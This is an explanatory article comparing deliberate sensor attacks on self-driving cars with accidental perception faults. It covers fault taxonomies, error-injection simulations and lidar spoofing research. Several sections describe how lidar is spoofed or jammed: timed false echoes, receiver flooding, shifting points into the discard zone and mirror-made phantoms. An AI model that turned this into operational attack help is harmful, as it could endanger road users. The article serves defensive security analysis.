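# Sensor spoofing and tampering in autonomous vehicles, and how they relate to accidental perception faults

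## What does a self-driving car perceive, and what counts as a fault or an attack?

An autonomous vehicle measures its surroundings with sensors, and its software uses the measurements to steer, accelerate and brake. Sensor spoofing and tampering are deliberate ways of corrupting those measurements or the data derived from them. Accidental faults, such as mud on a lens, a loose cable or a software bug, also corrupt them. An attack and an accidental fault can leave the driving software with the same incorrect information about the road.

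A self-driving car can fail to detect a stopped car ahead because of either a fault or an attack. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, should record echoes from the stopped car as a dense patch of points. A defect in the lidar's receiver could lose those points. Someone beside the road could also make them disappear by flooding a working receiver with light of the lidar's own wavelength, which hides the echoes. In either case, if no other sensor makes up for the loss, the planning software receives a list of nearby objects that neither includes the stopped car nor indicates why it is missing, and computes a path through the spot where the car is standing.

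### From sensor to steering

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light from each direction. It captures enough detail to read a sign, but it doesn't measure distance directly and works poorly in the dark. A lidar measures distance by emitting infrared pulses and timing their echoes. Light takes about 200 nanoseconds to reach a car 30 metres away and return. Each echo becomes one point in a three-dimensional "point cloud". Automotive radar sends out radio waves of steadily changing frequency and mixes each echo with the outgoing wave. The difference between the two gives both distance and speed. Radar keeps working in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse.

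A satellite positioning receiver, such as a GPS receiver, computes its own position from the arrival times of radio signals from satellites. It does not measure the car's surroundings. The vehicle combines this position with readings from an inertial measurement unit, which tracks acceleration and orientation and can keep the position estimate going when a tunnel blocks the satellite signals. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in the survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), report that the combined position is accurate to within centimetres in many vehicles.

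Each of these instruments only measures light, radio waves or motion, and software infers from the readings that a car is there. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes a general pipeline in which the sensors feed several programs at once. One works out where the vehicle is, another detects objects, and others find the lanes and the open road.

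The detector takes in an image or a point cloud and returns a set of boxes around objects. For a camera, each box comes with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. Sensor fusion then combines several sensors into one estimate. In early fusion, software merges raw or nearly raw data, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. This projection works only if the software has an exact record of the sensors' relative position and orientation. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software pairs a lidar box with a camera box when the area they share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold. The designers have to decide beforehand what the software does with a box that has no match.

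Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next, which identifies the stopped car as the same object and gives an estimate of its speed, here zero. A tracker normally carries an object through a few frames without a detection, so losing the car for a tenth of a second may not matter. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another survey abbreviated *SoK*, point out that tracking can also turn an error that appears in only some frames into a continuous one. Prediction estimates where everything will be over the next several seconds. The planner combines these results with the route, scores the space around the vehicle by how undesirable it would be to drive there, and computes a trajectory. The control system then sends commands over the vehicle's internal network, the CAN bus, to the units that operate the brakes and steering.

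The perception output, which the perception software passes to the planner, lists objects with their class, position and speed, and gives the vehicle's own position. A missed detection is a real object absent from the output. A phantom object is one that appears in the output but does not exist, and a displacement is a real object, or the vehicle itself, reported in the wrong place. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed list of six kinds of error. The planner has little defence against any of these errors because, as Khan and colleagues observe, each module in the chain relies on the one before it being right.

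Some newer vehicles have no such list to inspect. Autoware and Apollo, two widely used driving platforms, keep detection, tracking and prediction in separate modules, but end-to-end systems map raw sensor data directly to a plan and sometimes to control commands, according to *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes designs in between, where developers keep the modules but train them jointly. A sensor attack reaches all these systems by the same physical route, but an engineer investigating the missing car may have no agreed place to look. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving from their survey.

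### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which are often confused in ordinary speech. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers to its user departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to judge what the fault was, usually afterwards.

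In the stopped-car case, the defective receiver is the fault. It can lie dormant for weeks, until something stands in the direction that the dead element covers. The lidar's internal data then have a gap, which is an error, and the lidar fails when it sends out a point cloud with that gap. The "user" in these definitions can be another component, such as the detector. For the detector, the lidar's failure is an external fault, which causes an error inside the detector and then the detector's own failure. The same sequence repeats in later components until the vehicle fails to brake. For the planner, the missing car is an external fault, whatever happened upstream.

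The chain can also stop early. Redundancy stops some errors, as when the radar still detects the stopped car and the fusion software keeps it. Other errors have no effect because the system never uses the wrong value, such as an incorrect position for a car that has already turned off the road.

Avizienis and colleagues explicitly include interference from the roadside in this scheme. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, lists their eight criteria for sorting faults: whether a fault arises in development or in use, inside the system or outside it, from nature or from people, in hardware or in software, with a malicious objective or without one, deliberately or by mistake, through accident or incompetence, and permanently or for a time. Eight two-way choices would give 256 combinations, but many are impossible, since a natural fault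 such as corrosion can't be malicious. The 2004 paper lists 31 combinations as likely.

In the taxonomy, a fault is malicious when somebody's objective is to cause harm. Intent is a separate criterion that only distinguishes deliberate acts from mistakes. A technician who knowingly skips a lidar calibration to save time commits a deliberate fault with no malicious objective. The paper states that "a malicious external fault is an attack". One of its examples is somebody heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that let an intruder past the software's protections. The light from the roadside is also an attack, while the worn-out receiver is an internal, natural, hardware fault.

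An external fault can usually harm a system only if an internal fault lets it. Avizienis and colleagues call such an internal fault a vulnerability, and they note that an intrusion closely resembles ordinary physical interference that enters through missing shielding. A lidar receiver that accepts any light of the right wavelength has this kind of vulnerability, which exposes it to interference from a neighbouring vehicle's lidar as well as to attack.

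This choice of vocabulary lets engineers trace attacks and breakdowns along the same chain, but it does not show that the two behave alike. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of machines in which software controls physical processes, builds on the same idea and classifies every disturbance by its origin, the layer of the system where it appears, and its effect. Ordinary sensor noise and a counterfeit satellite signal both appear in the sensor layer and produce wrong values, so they differ only in origin. Besides accident and attack, Bulusu includes a third category of origin for mismatches between the software's model and the physical vehicle, such as miscalibration. In the 2004 paper's terms, miscalibration is a non-malicious fault unless someone caused it in order to do harm. That paper divides the non-malicious faults that people cause into accidental ones and ones due to incompetence. Below,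 "accidental fault" covers both, as well as natural faults such as wear.

### Broken parts and working parts that get it wrong

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs it. Tahoori's lecture course *Reliable Computing I* (2016) gives the example of a broken connection, which leaves a circuit open all the time. An intermittent fault comes and goes, as when a loose connection opens the circuit now and then, and it will recur because its cause is still there. A transient fault comes from a passing disturbance and ends with it. Vehicle examples from Nascimento and colleagues include a processor permanently damaged by overheating, a lidar cable that drops out only at certain temperatures, and a single flipped bit in sensor data after a burst of electromagnetic interference.

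The 2004 taxonomy uses these words a little differently. It classifies the persistence of faults as either permanent or transient, and uses "intermittent" for design faults that engineers cannot reliably reproduce and for transient physical faults. Attacks can have any of these durations. For example, a sticker on a road sign stays until someone removes it, and a flash of light lasts only an instant.

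In all of these accidental cases, something has gone wrong with a part. A performance limitation is a wrong result from a system whose parts all work as designed. For example, a detector trained on millions of upright cars may miss one lying on its side. ISO's international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers such risks but excludes component faults and cybersecurity threats.

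It is not always clear what to count as the fault. Nascimento and colleagues show a case in which an insect apparently landed on a rear camera, and the software that assembles the surround view produced a giant fly blocking the scene. One could blame the obstruction on the lens and call it an accidental fault, like dirt, or blame the software for having no way to reject an absurd obstacle. The scheme of Avizienis and colleagues covers both, since they also count it as a failure when a system meets an inadequate specification.

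### Ways of attacking perception

Spoofing means sending a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, such as counterfeit satellite signals that cause a receiver to compute the wrong position. Jamming means overwhelming a sensor or receiver with interference so that it loses the real signal, as with the flooded lidar. Tampering covers changes to the sensor, to its surroundings, or to its data after measurement.

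The term "adversarial example" comes from machine learning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an input specifically designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. Researchers who work with images often also require the change to be small. If $x$ is a natural image and $x'$ an altered copy, $x'$ counts as an adversarial example when the model misclassifies it and $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the difference between the images and $\epsilon$ is a small limit, for instance on the change to any single pixel. This condition is meant to keep the right answer the same, since a photograph of a car with imperceptible changes is still a photograph of a car.

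This condition is a poor fit for roads. A large printed pattern pasted on a lorry changes many pixels a great deal, yet people still recognise the lorry. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined exercise, because a model that fails even under such limits will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. The terms "spoofing" and "adversarial example" also overlap. False laser echoes that an attacker arranges to mislead a particular detector are both, since "spoofing" describes how a false input arrives and "adversarial example" describes what it is designed to do.

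Attacks also differ in whether they target the signal, the scene or the data. An attack on the signal changes the light or radio waves before they reach the receiver, so the sensor measures the wrong thing. An attack on the scene puts a real object in front of the vehicle, such as a patterned patch or something oddly shaped. The sensor may measure the object correctly, but the software misinterprets it. An attack on the data leaves the scene and the measurement intact but corrupts the information afterward, as when an intruder alters, delays or replays messages on a network, or another car sends false reports by radio. Surveys differ in which of these attacks they cover. Zhang and colleagues include false signals and physical objects but exclude attacks on the networks of connected vehicles, while Bulusu covers replayed messages and false commands on the CAN bus. The defenses differ too,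 since a more selective lidar receiver doesn't stop an attack that uses a patch, nor does encrypting the network prevent false echoes.

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to cause any error or a particular one, such as making the system miss a specific stopped car. For knowledge, NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the model, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the results. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Capabilities on the road are largely physical: how close the attacker can get, for how long, and whether the target is moving.

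The 2004 taxonomy by Avizienis and colleagues barely covers these points. It classifies only non-malicious faults by capability, where capability refers to the competence of the people involved.

Claims about defences depend on a threat model too. An attacker with no limits could rewrite the neural network, so the claim that a perception system is secure is trivially false unless it limits what the attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows in full how a defence works and lacks only small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as an encryption key. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. A stranger at the roadside may be unable to carry out an attack that succeeds nine times in ten for someone with a copy of the detector's software. Carlini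 and colleagues also suspect that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

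## Do attacks and accidents produce the same perception errors?

A vehicle's perception can be corrupted in many ways, but its output has a simple format, so it can only be wrong in a few ways. It can include phantom objects, miss real ones, give an object the wrong position, class or speed, or arrive late. Anyone studying how a planner handles an undetected car may therefore not need to know what caused the error.

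Surveys of attacks support this. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 121 papers, sorted the attacks into 34 kinds, and traced each kind through the vehicle's software. Lasers, printed patches, sound waves and counterfeit satellite signals all lead to a short list of errors: false objects, missed objects, wrong classes, wrong positions, late detections, and mistakes about where the vehicle itself is or what the lanes and signals are. An earlier survey by Xu, Han and colleagues, *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, sorted the attacks in 71 papers into only five categories, based on what each attack falsified: the vehicle's position, its velocity, nearby objects, the lanes, or the vehicle's mission. It left out jamming, partly because an attacker has less control over the vehicle when blocking a sensor than when falsifying its readings.

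Accidental causes produce much the same perception errors as attacks. In the table below, the malicious causes come from Zhang and colleagues, and most of the accidental ones come from Nascimento and colleagues. The accidental cause of phantom objects comes from *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026), a study of vehicles that combine their own sensor data with data they receive by radio.

| Error in the perception output | An accidental cause | A malicious cause |
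|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | An error in satellite positioning keeps the software from matching a car reported by radio with the same car seen by the vehicle's own sensors, so the car appears twice | Laser pulses timed to look like a lidar's own echoes |
| Missed detection | Components that have fallen out of synchronisation | A printed patch that hides an object from a camera-based detector |
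| Blind region | Damage to part of a camera's image sensor | Laser light that masks a lidar's real echoes from some directions |
| Displacement by distance | Drift in a sensor's calibration | A patch that makes a radar measure the wrong range |
| Displacement by angle | A jolt that knocks a camera out of alignment | Radio signals that make a radar echo seem to come from the wrong direction |
| Delay | An overloaded processor | False lidar points that slow the detector down |

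In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, an error from one attacked sensor often reaches the perception output only if that sensor dominates the fusion. The same condition applies to errors from a damaged sensor.

The boundaries between the rows depend on how researchers score the output. *Fusion or Confusion?* counts a detection as a ghost if it is more than 5 metres from the real object. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) matches a detection to a real object up to 10 metres away. A car reported 7 metres from its true position would therefore be a ghost in the first study and a displaced car in the second.

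### Injected errors at an intersection

Nascimento and colleagues tested all six kinds of error in a simulator. The November 2026 version of their paper, first released in 2025, reports 18,356 crossings of one intersection without traffic lights. In each run, a self-driving car tries to cross a one-way street while five cars with the right of way come from the left, accelerating from rest to as much as 54 km/h. The controller predicts when the intersection will be empty, picks the nearest gap the car can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of that gap. A run ends when the car gets across, collides, or stops permanently because no safe gap appears.

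The simulated car gets a list of the other cars' positions from software instead of processing images or point clouds. The software takes the true positions from the simulator, removes cars that are out of range or hidden, adds ordinary measurement error, and passes the list to the controller. In 8,695 baseline runs, the controller received this list unchanged. In the other 9,661, it received a list that had been altered just before it arrived, a method called perception-output injection.

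To create a missed detection, they deleted one of the first three cars from the list. For a phantom, they added a car that did not exist. A blind region removed every car inside a strip 40, 50 or 60 degrees wide on the left. Angular drift rotated the detected cars' positions by 5 to 25 degrees, and latency delayed the list by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds. For linear drift, they multiplied each car's distance from the intersection by $1+u$, where $u$ is a random number between −1 and 1 that stayed the same for all cars throughout a run, so every distance could shrink to almost nothing or as much as double.

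The paper reports the effect on collisions as odds ratios. If a collision has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio is the odds with injected errors divided by the baseline odds. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The baseline odds were about 0.01, or roughly one collision in a hundred crossings. An odds ratio of 5.20 therefore corresponds to odds of about 0.05, or roughly five collisions in a hundred. When collisions are this rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities.

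Across all six kinds of error combined, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times the baseline odds. The car's minimum distance from the nearest crossing vehicle averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and was 1.60 metres shorter in the runs with injection switched on.

| Injected error | Odds ratio for collision | 95% confidence interval | Loss of minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 | 1.42 m |
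| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom object | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 | 1.60 m |
| Latency | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 (not significant) | 0.68–2.74 | 1.52 m |

Errors that removed cars from the list caused the most collisions. The result for linear drift is too imprecise to show that this error is harmless, since its interval runs from lower odds of a collision than in the baseline to nearly three times the baseline odds.

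These ratios are averages over settings that had very different effects. Rotating the cars' positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while none of the leftward rotations changed them significantly. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The effect also depended on which car the researchers altered. The odds ratio was 6.09 for the first car in the line, 5.00 for the second, and 0.24 for the third, which means fewer collisions than with no injected error. Those three figures pool missed detections with phantoms, so they don't show whether hiding the third car or adding a phantom made the crossing safer. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the pattern to the layout and timing of this scenario.

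The duration of an error also mattered, with permanent errors giving an odds ratio of 3.86 and intermittent ones 2.34. The way the researchers injected the errors makes this difference more striking. They used five injection probabilities: 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent. For an intermittent error, the software drew at random in every control cycle, about 69 times a second, so nearly every run contained some error. For a permanent error, it drew only once, at the start of the run, and if the draw failed, the run had no error. The five probabilities average 18 per cent, so about four in five of the "permanent" runs should have contained no injected error, yet the group still had more collisions. In the runs where a permanent error was present, the odds must have been well above 3.86 times the baseline.

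The same arithmetic casts doubt on the distance figures. Minimum distance fell by almost as much at an injection probability of 1 per cent (1.62 metres) as at 50 per cent (1.77 metres). In the permanent group it fell by 1.73 metres on average. If the four-fifths of those runs without an error had behaved like the baseline, the remaining fifth would need an average minimum distance below zero to produce that result. Something besides the injected errors probably differed between the baseline runs and the others, so the loss of distance is weak evidence about any of the six errors. The collision figures are what one would expect if the errors caused the collisions. The odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline at 1 or 5 per cent, then rose to 2.36, 3.47 and 8.53 times the baseline at 10, 25 and 50 per cent. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report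 how many errors were actually active.

The paper also warns against generalizing the size of these effects to other settings. The experiment used one scenario and one simple controller, and its perception output came from the simulator's ground truth rather than a real detector. It did not model an attacker either. Errors began at random and were not timed to the traffic. The paper's comment on attacks is a remark in its review of earlier work that "different perturbation mechanisms can produce similar perception-output anomalies". The experiment measures what happens once such an anomaly exists, not whether attacks and faults produce the anomalies in the same way or equally often.

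### The same method with an attack as the label

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, used almost the same method but described the injected errors as the effects of attacks. They temporarily removed real obstacles from a simulated vehicle's object list, added false ones, scaled distances by a constant factor, or made detections flicker. They then passed the list to two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

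When the vehicle failed to detect the car ahead on a highway for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The car had usually reappeared by then, but the braking controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. A phantom object triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs, often after less than 0.3 seconds. The vehicle hit nothing in these runs, but the car behind might run into it. Overstating distances by 20 per cent delayed braking by half a second, and flickering detections made the vehicle alternate between braking and accelerating in about half of the runs.

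None of these four alterations is specific to attacks. A loose cable can also make a car vanish for half a second, and the controllers would respond the same way. Ganiuly and colleagues argue that attacks are different because their errors persist and are consistent with one another over time, while designers expect ordinary errors to be brief and unrelated. Designers may expect this, but permanent and intermittent faults also violate those expectations. The paper also gives weak evidence linking the alterations to real attacks. It cites a general overview of lidar imaging for its claim that attacks on lidar typically produce this limited set of errors.

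Phantoms more than doubled the odds of a collision in the intersection experiment but caused no collisions in the highway experiment. The controllers had different tasks. On the highway, a false obstacle leads to braking, while at the intersection it can lead the controller to choose a different gap in the traffic. Piazzoni and colleagues noted more generally in 2023 that one planner may handle phantoms well and misclassified objects badly, while another does the reverse. A ranking of errors by danger therefore applies only to a particular planner in a particular scenario, whether attacks or accidents caused the errors.

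Ganiuly and colleagues also tried some safeguards that don't use information about what caused an error. One allowed emergency braking only after an obstacle had appeared in three consecutive frames, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. Such a rule removes brief phantom obstacles but not long-lasting ones, whether an attack or an accident caused them.

### Perception Error Models

The idea of altering the object list in a simulator is older than either experiment. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a Perception Error Model, a piece of software that stands in for a vehicle's sensors and perception software together. Let $W$ be the real objects around the vehicle and $\tilde{W}$ the perceived ones. Then

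$$\tilde{W} = W + E, \qquad R = DP(\tilde{W}) = DP(W + E),$$

where $E$ is the perception error, $DP$ is the driving policy, which covers the planner's decisions, and $R$ is the vehicle's response. The plus sign is loose notation, because $E$ includes missing objects, false objects and wrong classes as well as errors in numbers such as position. The model takes $W$ from the simulator and returns roughly the $\tilde{W}$ that the real system would have produced. The simulator then doesn't have to generate camera images or lidar echoes, which takes a great deal of computing and is hard to do realistically.

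In 2020 Piazzoni and colleagues wrote perception errors by hand and fed them to Apollo's planner. In one test, the vehicle followed a car that occasionally disappeared from the list of detected objects. Detecting the car more often made the drive safer only up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even at a low detection rate, the vehicle could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

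Frequent, brief errors were tolerable when the vehicle was following another car, but dangerous in a test with a jaywalking pedestrian. The researchers had designed this test after the fatal collision between a test vehicle and a pedestrian in March 2018. The vehicle detected the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes failed to link the detections between frames and treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of this error approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so the planner did not predict that their paths would cross and did not brake.

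By 2023 the group could learn the errors from recordings. Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives in which people have marked the true position of each object. They divided the area around the vehicle into zones by distance and direction, and subdivided these by how much of an object was visible. For each combination of zone and visibility, they estimated how likely an object is to switch between detected and undetected from one moment to the next, and how far off its reported position tends to be. Because the probability of detection depends on whether the software detected the object a moment earlier, the resulting model can reproduce long gaps in detection as well as isolated misses.

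They then ran each combination of scenario and sensor set 500 times. The vehicle came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of runs with errors learned from the camera alone, and in none with errors learned from lidar or from all the sensors together. The camera-based system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but got the pedestrian's position wrong.

The learned model cannot produce a phantom object. It goes through the real objects one at a time, determines whether the vehicle detects each one, and shifts the position of each detected object by a random error. Every object in its output therefore corresponds to a real one. The definition allows the perceived list to have any length, so this limit applies only to the 2023 version. To add phantoms, a researcher would need a separate rule for where and when they appear and how long they last. The intersection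 experiment did this in the simplest way, by adding an extra car to the list.

The gap matters for any comparison with attacks, since fabricating objects is among the most common attack goals in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Another limit, which is easier to overlook, is that a learned model's probabilities come from recordings of ordinary driving. They describe how often and for how long Apollo's software loses an object under those conditions, but not how long an object stays missing when someone is trying to hide it.

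### From equal outputs to equal actions

These experiments all assume that a planner given the same list of perceived objects will do the same thing, whatever produced the list. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on using the planner's needs to direct perception, defines a planner as a function from the states of the perceived objects to an action. This definition implies, without any experiment, that the planner computes the same path if a dirty lidar and a laser attack both remove the same stopped car and leave the rest of the list the same.

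Real planners need a few more conditions. The definition holds the vehicle's own state, such as its speed, fixed, and many planners also remember something from earlier moments. For a planner with memory, the action at time $t$ is

$$a_t = \pi(\tilde{W}_t, x_t, m_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the vehicle's own state and $m_t$ is whatever the planner has stored. Equal lists lead to equal actions only if $x_t$ and $m_t$ are equal too. Researchers have to take care of this in practice. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared what a planner called PDM-Closed does with the true objects and with the output of two detectors, in 1,440 recorded situations. Because PDM-Closed carries internal state, the researchers created a fresh copy of it for each version of the list. Otherwise what the planner had stored from one list could have affected its response to the next. A planner that makes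 random choices would also need the same random numbers.

The argument covers a whole drive only if the lists match at every step. Two vehicles that start in the same state will then take the same actions throughout. If the lists match at one moment but differed in the seconds before, the planners may have stored different information and may act differently.

A worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) shows how much the order of errors can matter. As a vehicle approaches a stopped car, its tracker drops the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses then lead to a crash. If the same fourteen misses are scattered among successful detections so that nine never occur in a row, the tracker never drops the car, even though each missed frame looks the same in both cases.

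Equal error rates don't show that attacks and accidents produce the same errors, because the errors may be grouped differently over time. Suppose a detector misses the car in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in every frame of a given fourteen-frame stretch is $0.1^{14}$, which is negligible. If the overall rate is still 10 per cent but a miss is followed by another miss nine times out of ten, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.9^{13}$, or about 1 in 40.

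The second pattern can also come from an accidental fault, since a dead receiver element can hide a car just as persistently as an attack. To find out whether attacks and faults resemble each other over time, someone would have to record both on comparable vehicles and compare how often errors occur, how long they last, what order they come in, and what the traffic is doing when they begin. An attacker may be able to choose when the errors begin and which car to hide. None of the experiments above includes this comparison. Nascimento and colleagues drew their errors at random, Ganiuly and colleagues set the durations themselves, and Piazzoni and colleagues learned theirs from ordinary driving.

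## How can lidar and radar be made to report false objects or miss real ones?

The simulations described so far wrote errors directly into the list of objects. On the road, an attacker has to produce those errors through a sensor, and how lidar and radar measure distance determines which errors are possible. It also explains many of their accidental errors.

### How a lidar places a point

For each laser pulse, a lidar calculates the distance to whatever reflected it as

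$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time between pulse and echo. The division by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. An echo that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse gives $(3\times10^{8} \times 200\times10^{-9})/2 = 30$ metres, and each nanosecond of error moves the point by 15 centimetres.

A basic lidar measurement does not identify the source of the light it detects. If another pulse of the right wavelength reaches the receiver 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 15 metres away in whatever direction it was scanning. Enough false points in a suitable arrangement make the object detector report a car.

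The false pulse can also erase the real point at 30 metres, because many lidars keep only the strongest peak in each measurement. An attacker who floods the receiver with pulses at random times therefore scatters a real car's points all over the scene, and the detector no longer finds anything shaped like a car. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* that the real echo still reaches the receiver, but it is usually weaker than the attacker's pulses. An attacker can also remove an object by shifting its points to within a metre or so of the lidar, since most lidars discard readings that close because their timing is unreliable.

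Weather, dirt and reflections have similar effects. Raindrops and fog reflect part of each pulse early, which creates false points nearby and weakens the echo from a car behind them. Dirt on the lidar's window blocks outgoing and returning light and leaves a gap in the data, as would an optical film placed over the window. Glass and polished metal redirect the pulse. Suppose a pulse bounces off a shop window 10 metres away, hits a car 12 metres further along its new path and returns the same way. It has travelled 22 metres in each direction. The lidar calculates the car's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so the car appears 22 metres away, behind the glass.

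*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses mirrors to create such reflections on purpose. A vehicle running Autoware stopped for the phantom object. With the mirrors at a shallow angle, the phantom appeared only when the vehicle was a few metres away, and the vehicle braked abruptly. At a different angle, it appeared earlier in the approach. A parked lorry with polished sides could produce the same kind of phantom by accident.

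### From a handful of false points to thousands

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024) traces the first lidar spoofing attack to Petit and colleagues in 2015, who sent the lidar's own light back to it after a delay and created at least 200 false points. A delay can only lengthen the round-trip time $t$, so the false object always appeared in the same direction as the attacker's device but farther away. The attack was therefore of little use against a car, because the device itself was the nearer obstacle.

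Shin and colleagues removed this limit in 2017. Older lidars fire pulses at fixed intervals, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict the next and time a false echo to arrive before the real one. Their method created only about ten false points. They also tried to blind the lidar with continuous light and hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres square for less than four seconds.

In 2019 Cao and colleagues produced a false object with 60 lidar points. They searched for arrangements that a neural-network detector would classify as a vehicle, although a real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across some 15 degrees. In 2023 Cao and a different group shifted about 4,000 points into the zone that the lidar discards, enough to hide a real pedestrian. They tested moving targets at speeds up to 5 km/h, with the attacker up to 10 metres away.

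Nearly all this work used a single lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16, which dates from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine models, six of them from a newer generation. With better optics, they injected more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16's output across more than 80 degrees. That is enough to imitate a complete car, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit any weakness in the object detector.

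Of the seven models in the main comparison, however, only the VLP-16 could be made to show a chosen shape. A slightly later Velodyne model fires two lasers at once, and a false pulse reaches both receivers, so the false points always come in pairs at the same distance. On the newer models, features that manufacturers had added to stop lidars from interfering with one another got in the way.

### How pulse coding hinders spoofing

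When two cars with lidars meet at a junction, each lidar can receive the other's pulses. If both fire at fixed intervals, the other car's pulses may arrive at nearly the same delay many times in a row and form a stable false surface. Timing randomisation prevents this by varying the interval between pulses, so that the other car's pulses produce scattered points. It also defeats an attacker who has to predict the next pulse. A timing uncertainty of $\Delta t$ becomes a distance error of $c\,\Delta t/2$, and in the five lidars that Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured, the standard deviation of this error ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres.

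A lidar with pulse fingerprinting sends a pair of pulses for each measurement, varies the gap between them, and rejects returns that have a different gap. Light from a neighbouring lidar or an attacker rarely has the right gap.

The researchers estimated how much these features help by modelling the false points an attacker could produce on each lidar and giving them to several object detectors, with the false car at 15 distances up to 14 metres. Without timing randomisation, five detector designs reported the false car in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. With it, their averages fell to between 16 and 34 per cent. More randomness did not always give more protection. One detector reported the false car 2 per cent of the time when the points scattered by about a metre and a half, but 60 per cent when they scattered by up to 191 metres.

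The detector's training data mattered at least as much. Despite the randomisation, a detector trained on the nuScenes recordings reported the false car every time, while the same design trained on data from the Apollo project reported it 10 per cent of the time on average. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points. That sensitivity presumably helps it find distant cars, which return few points, but it also lets a poorly formed false car pass as real.

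Fingerprinting blocked far more points. Only 113, about 2 per cent of those attempted, got through on the one model in the comparison that relied on it. Yet when the researchers reduced a well-formed false car to 100 points, the detectors' average rate of reporting it fell by only 3 per cent. This part of the study assumes that the attacker chose the pattern of the points that get through, so it is closer to a worst case than to a measured attack.

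Lidar pulse codes give limited protection against spoofing because they were designed to reject stray pulses from other lidars. A simple code is enough for that, but an attacker who sends pulses fast enough will sometimes match it by chance. A longer code would make such matches rarer, but *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) explains that doubling the number of pulses per measurement doubles the laser power over a given time. Because that power has to stay safe for people's eyes, a longer code reduces the range at which the lidar can detect objects.

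Timing randomisation offers little protection against removal, because an attacker who floods the receiver does not need to know when the lidar will fire. In tests by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, flooding removed 78 per cent of the points in the affected sector on the VLP-16 and 80 per cent on a newer lidar with timing randomisation. Outdoors, flooding kept Apollo's detector from finding any of five real cars for more than ten seconds. The lidar with fingerprinting lost only about 2 per cent of its points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later concentrated the flood in the moments when the lidar was scanning the target's direction, and removed at least 96 per cent of the points on two fingerprinted models. In one stationary test, a car 12 metres away went undetected 98 per cent of the time over 15 seconds.

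Neither kind of coding prevents lidar errors caused by a mirror, whether an attacker or a builder put it there, because the mirror returns the lidar's own light with the right timing and fingerprint.

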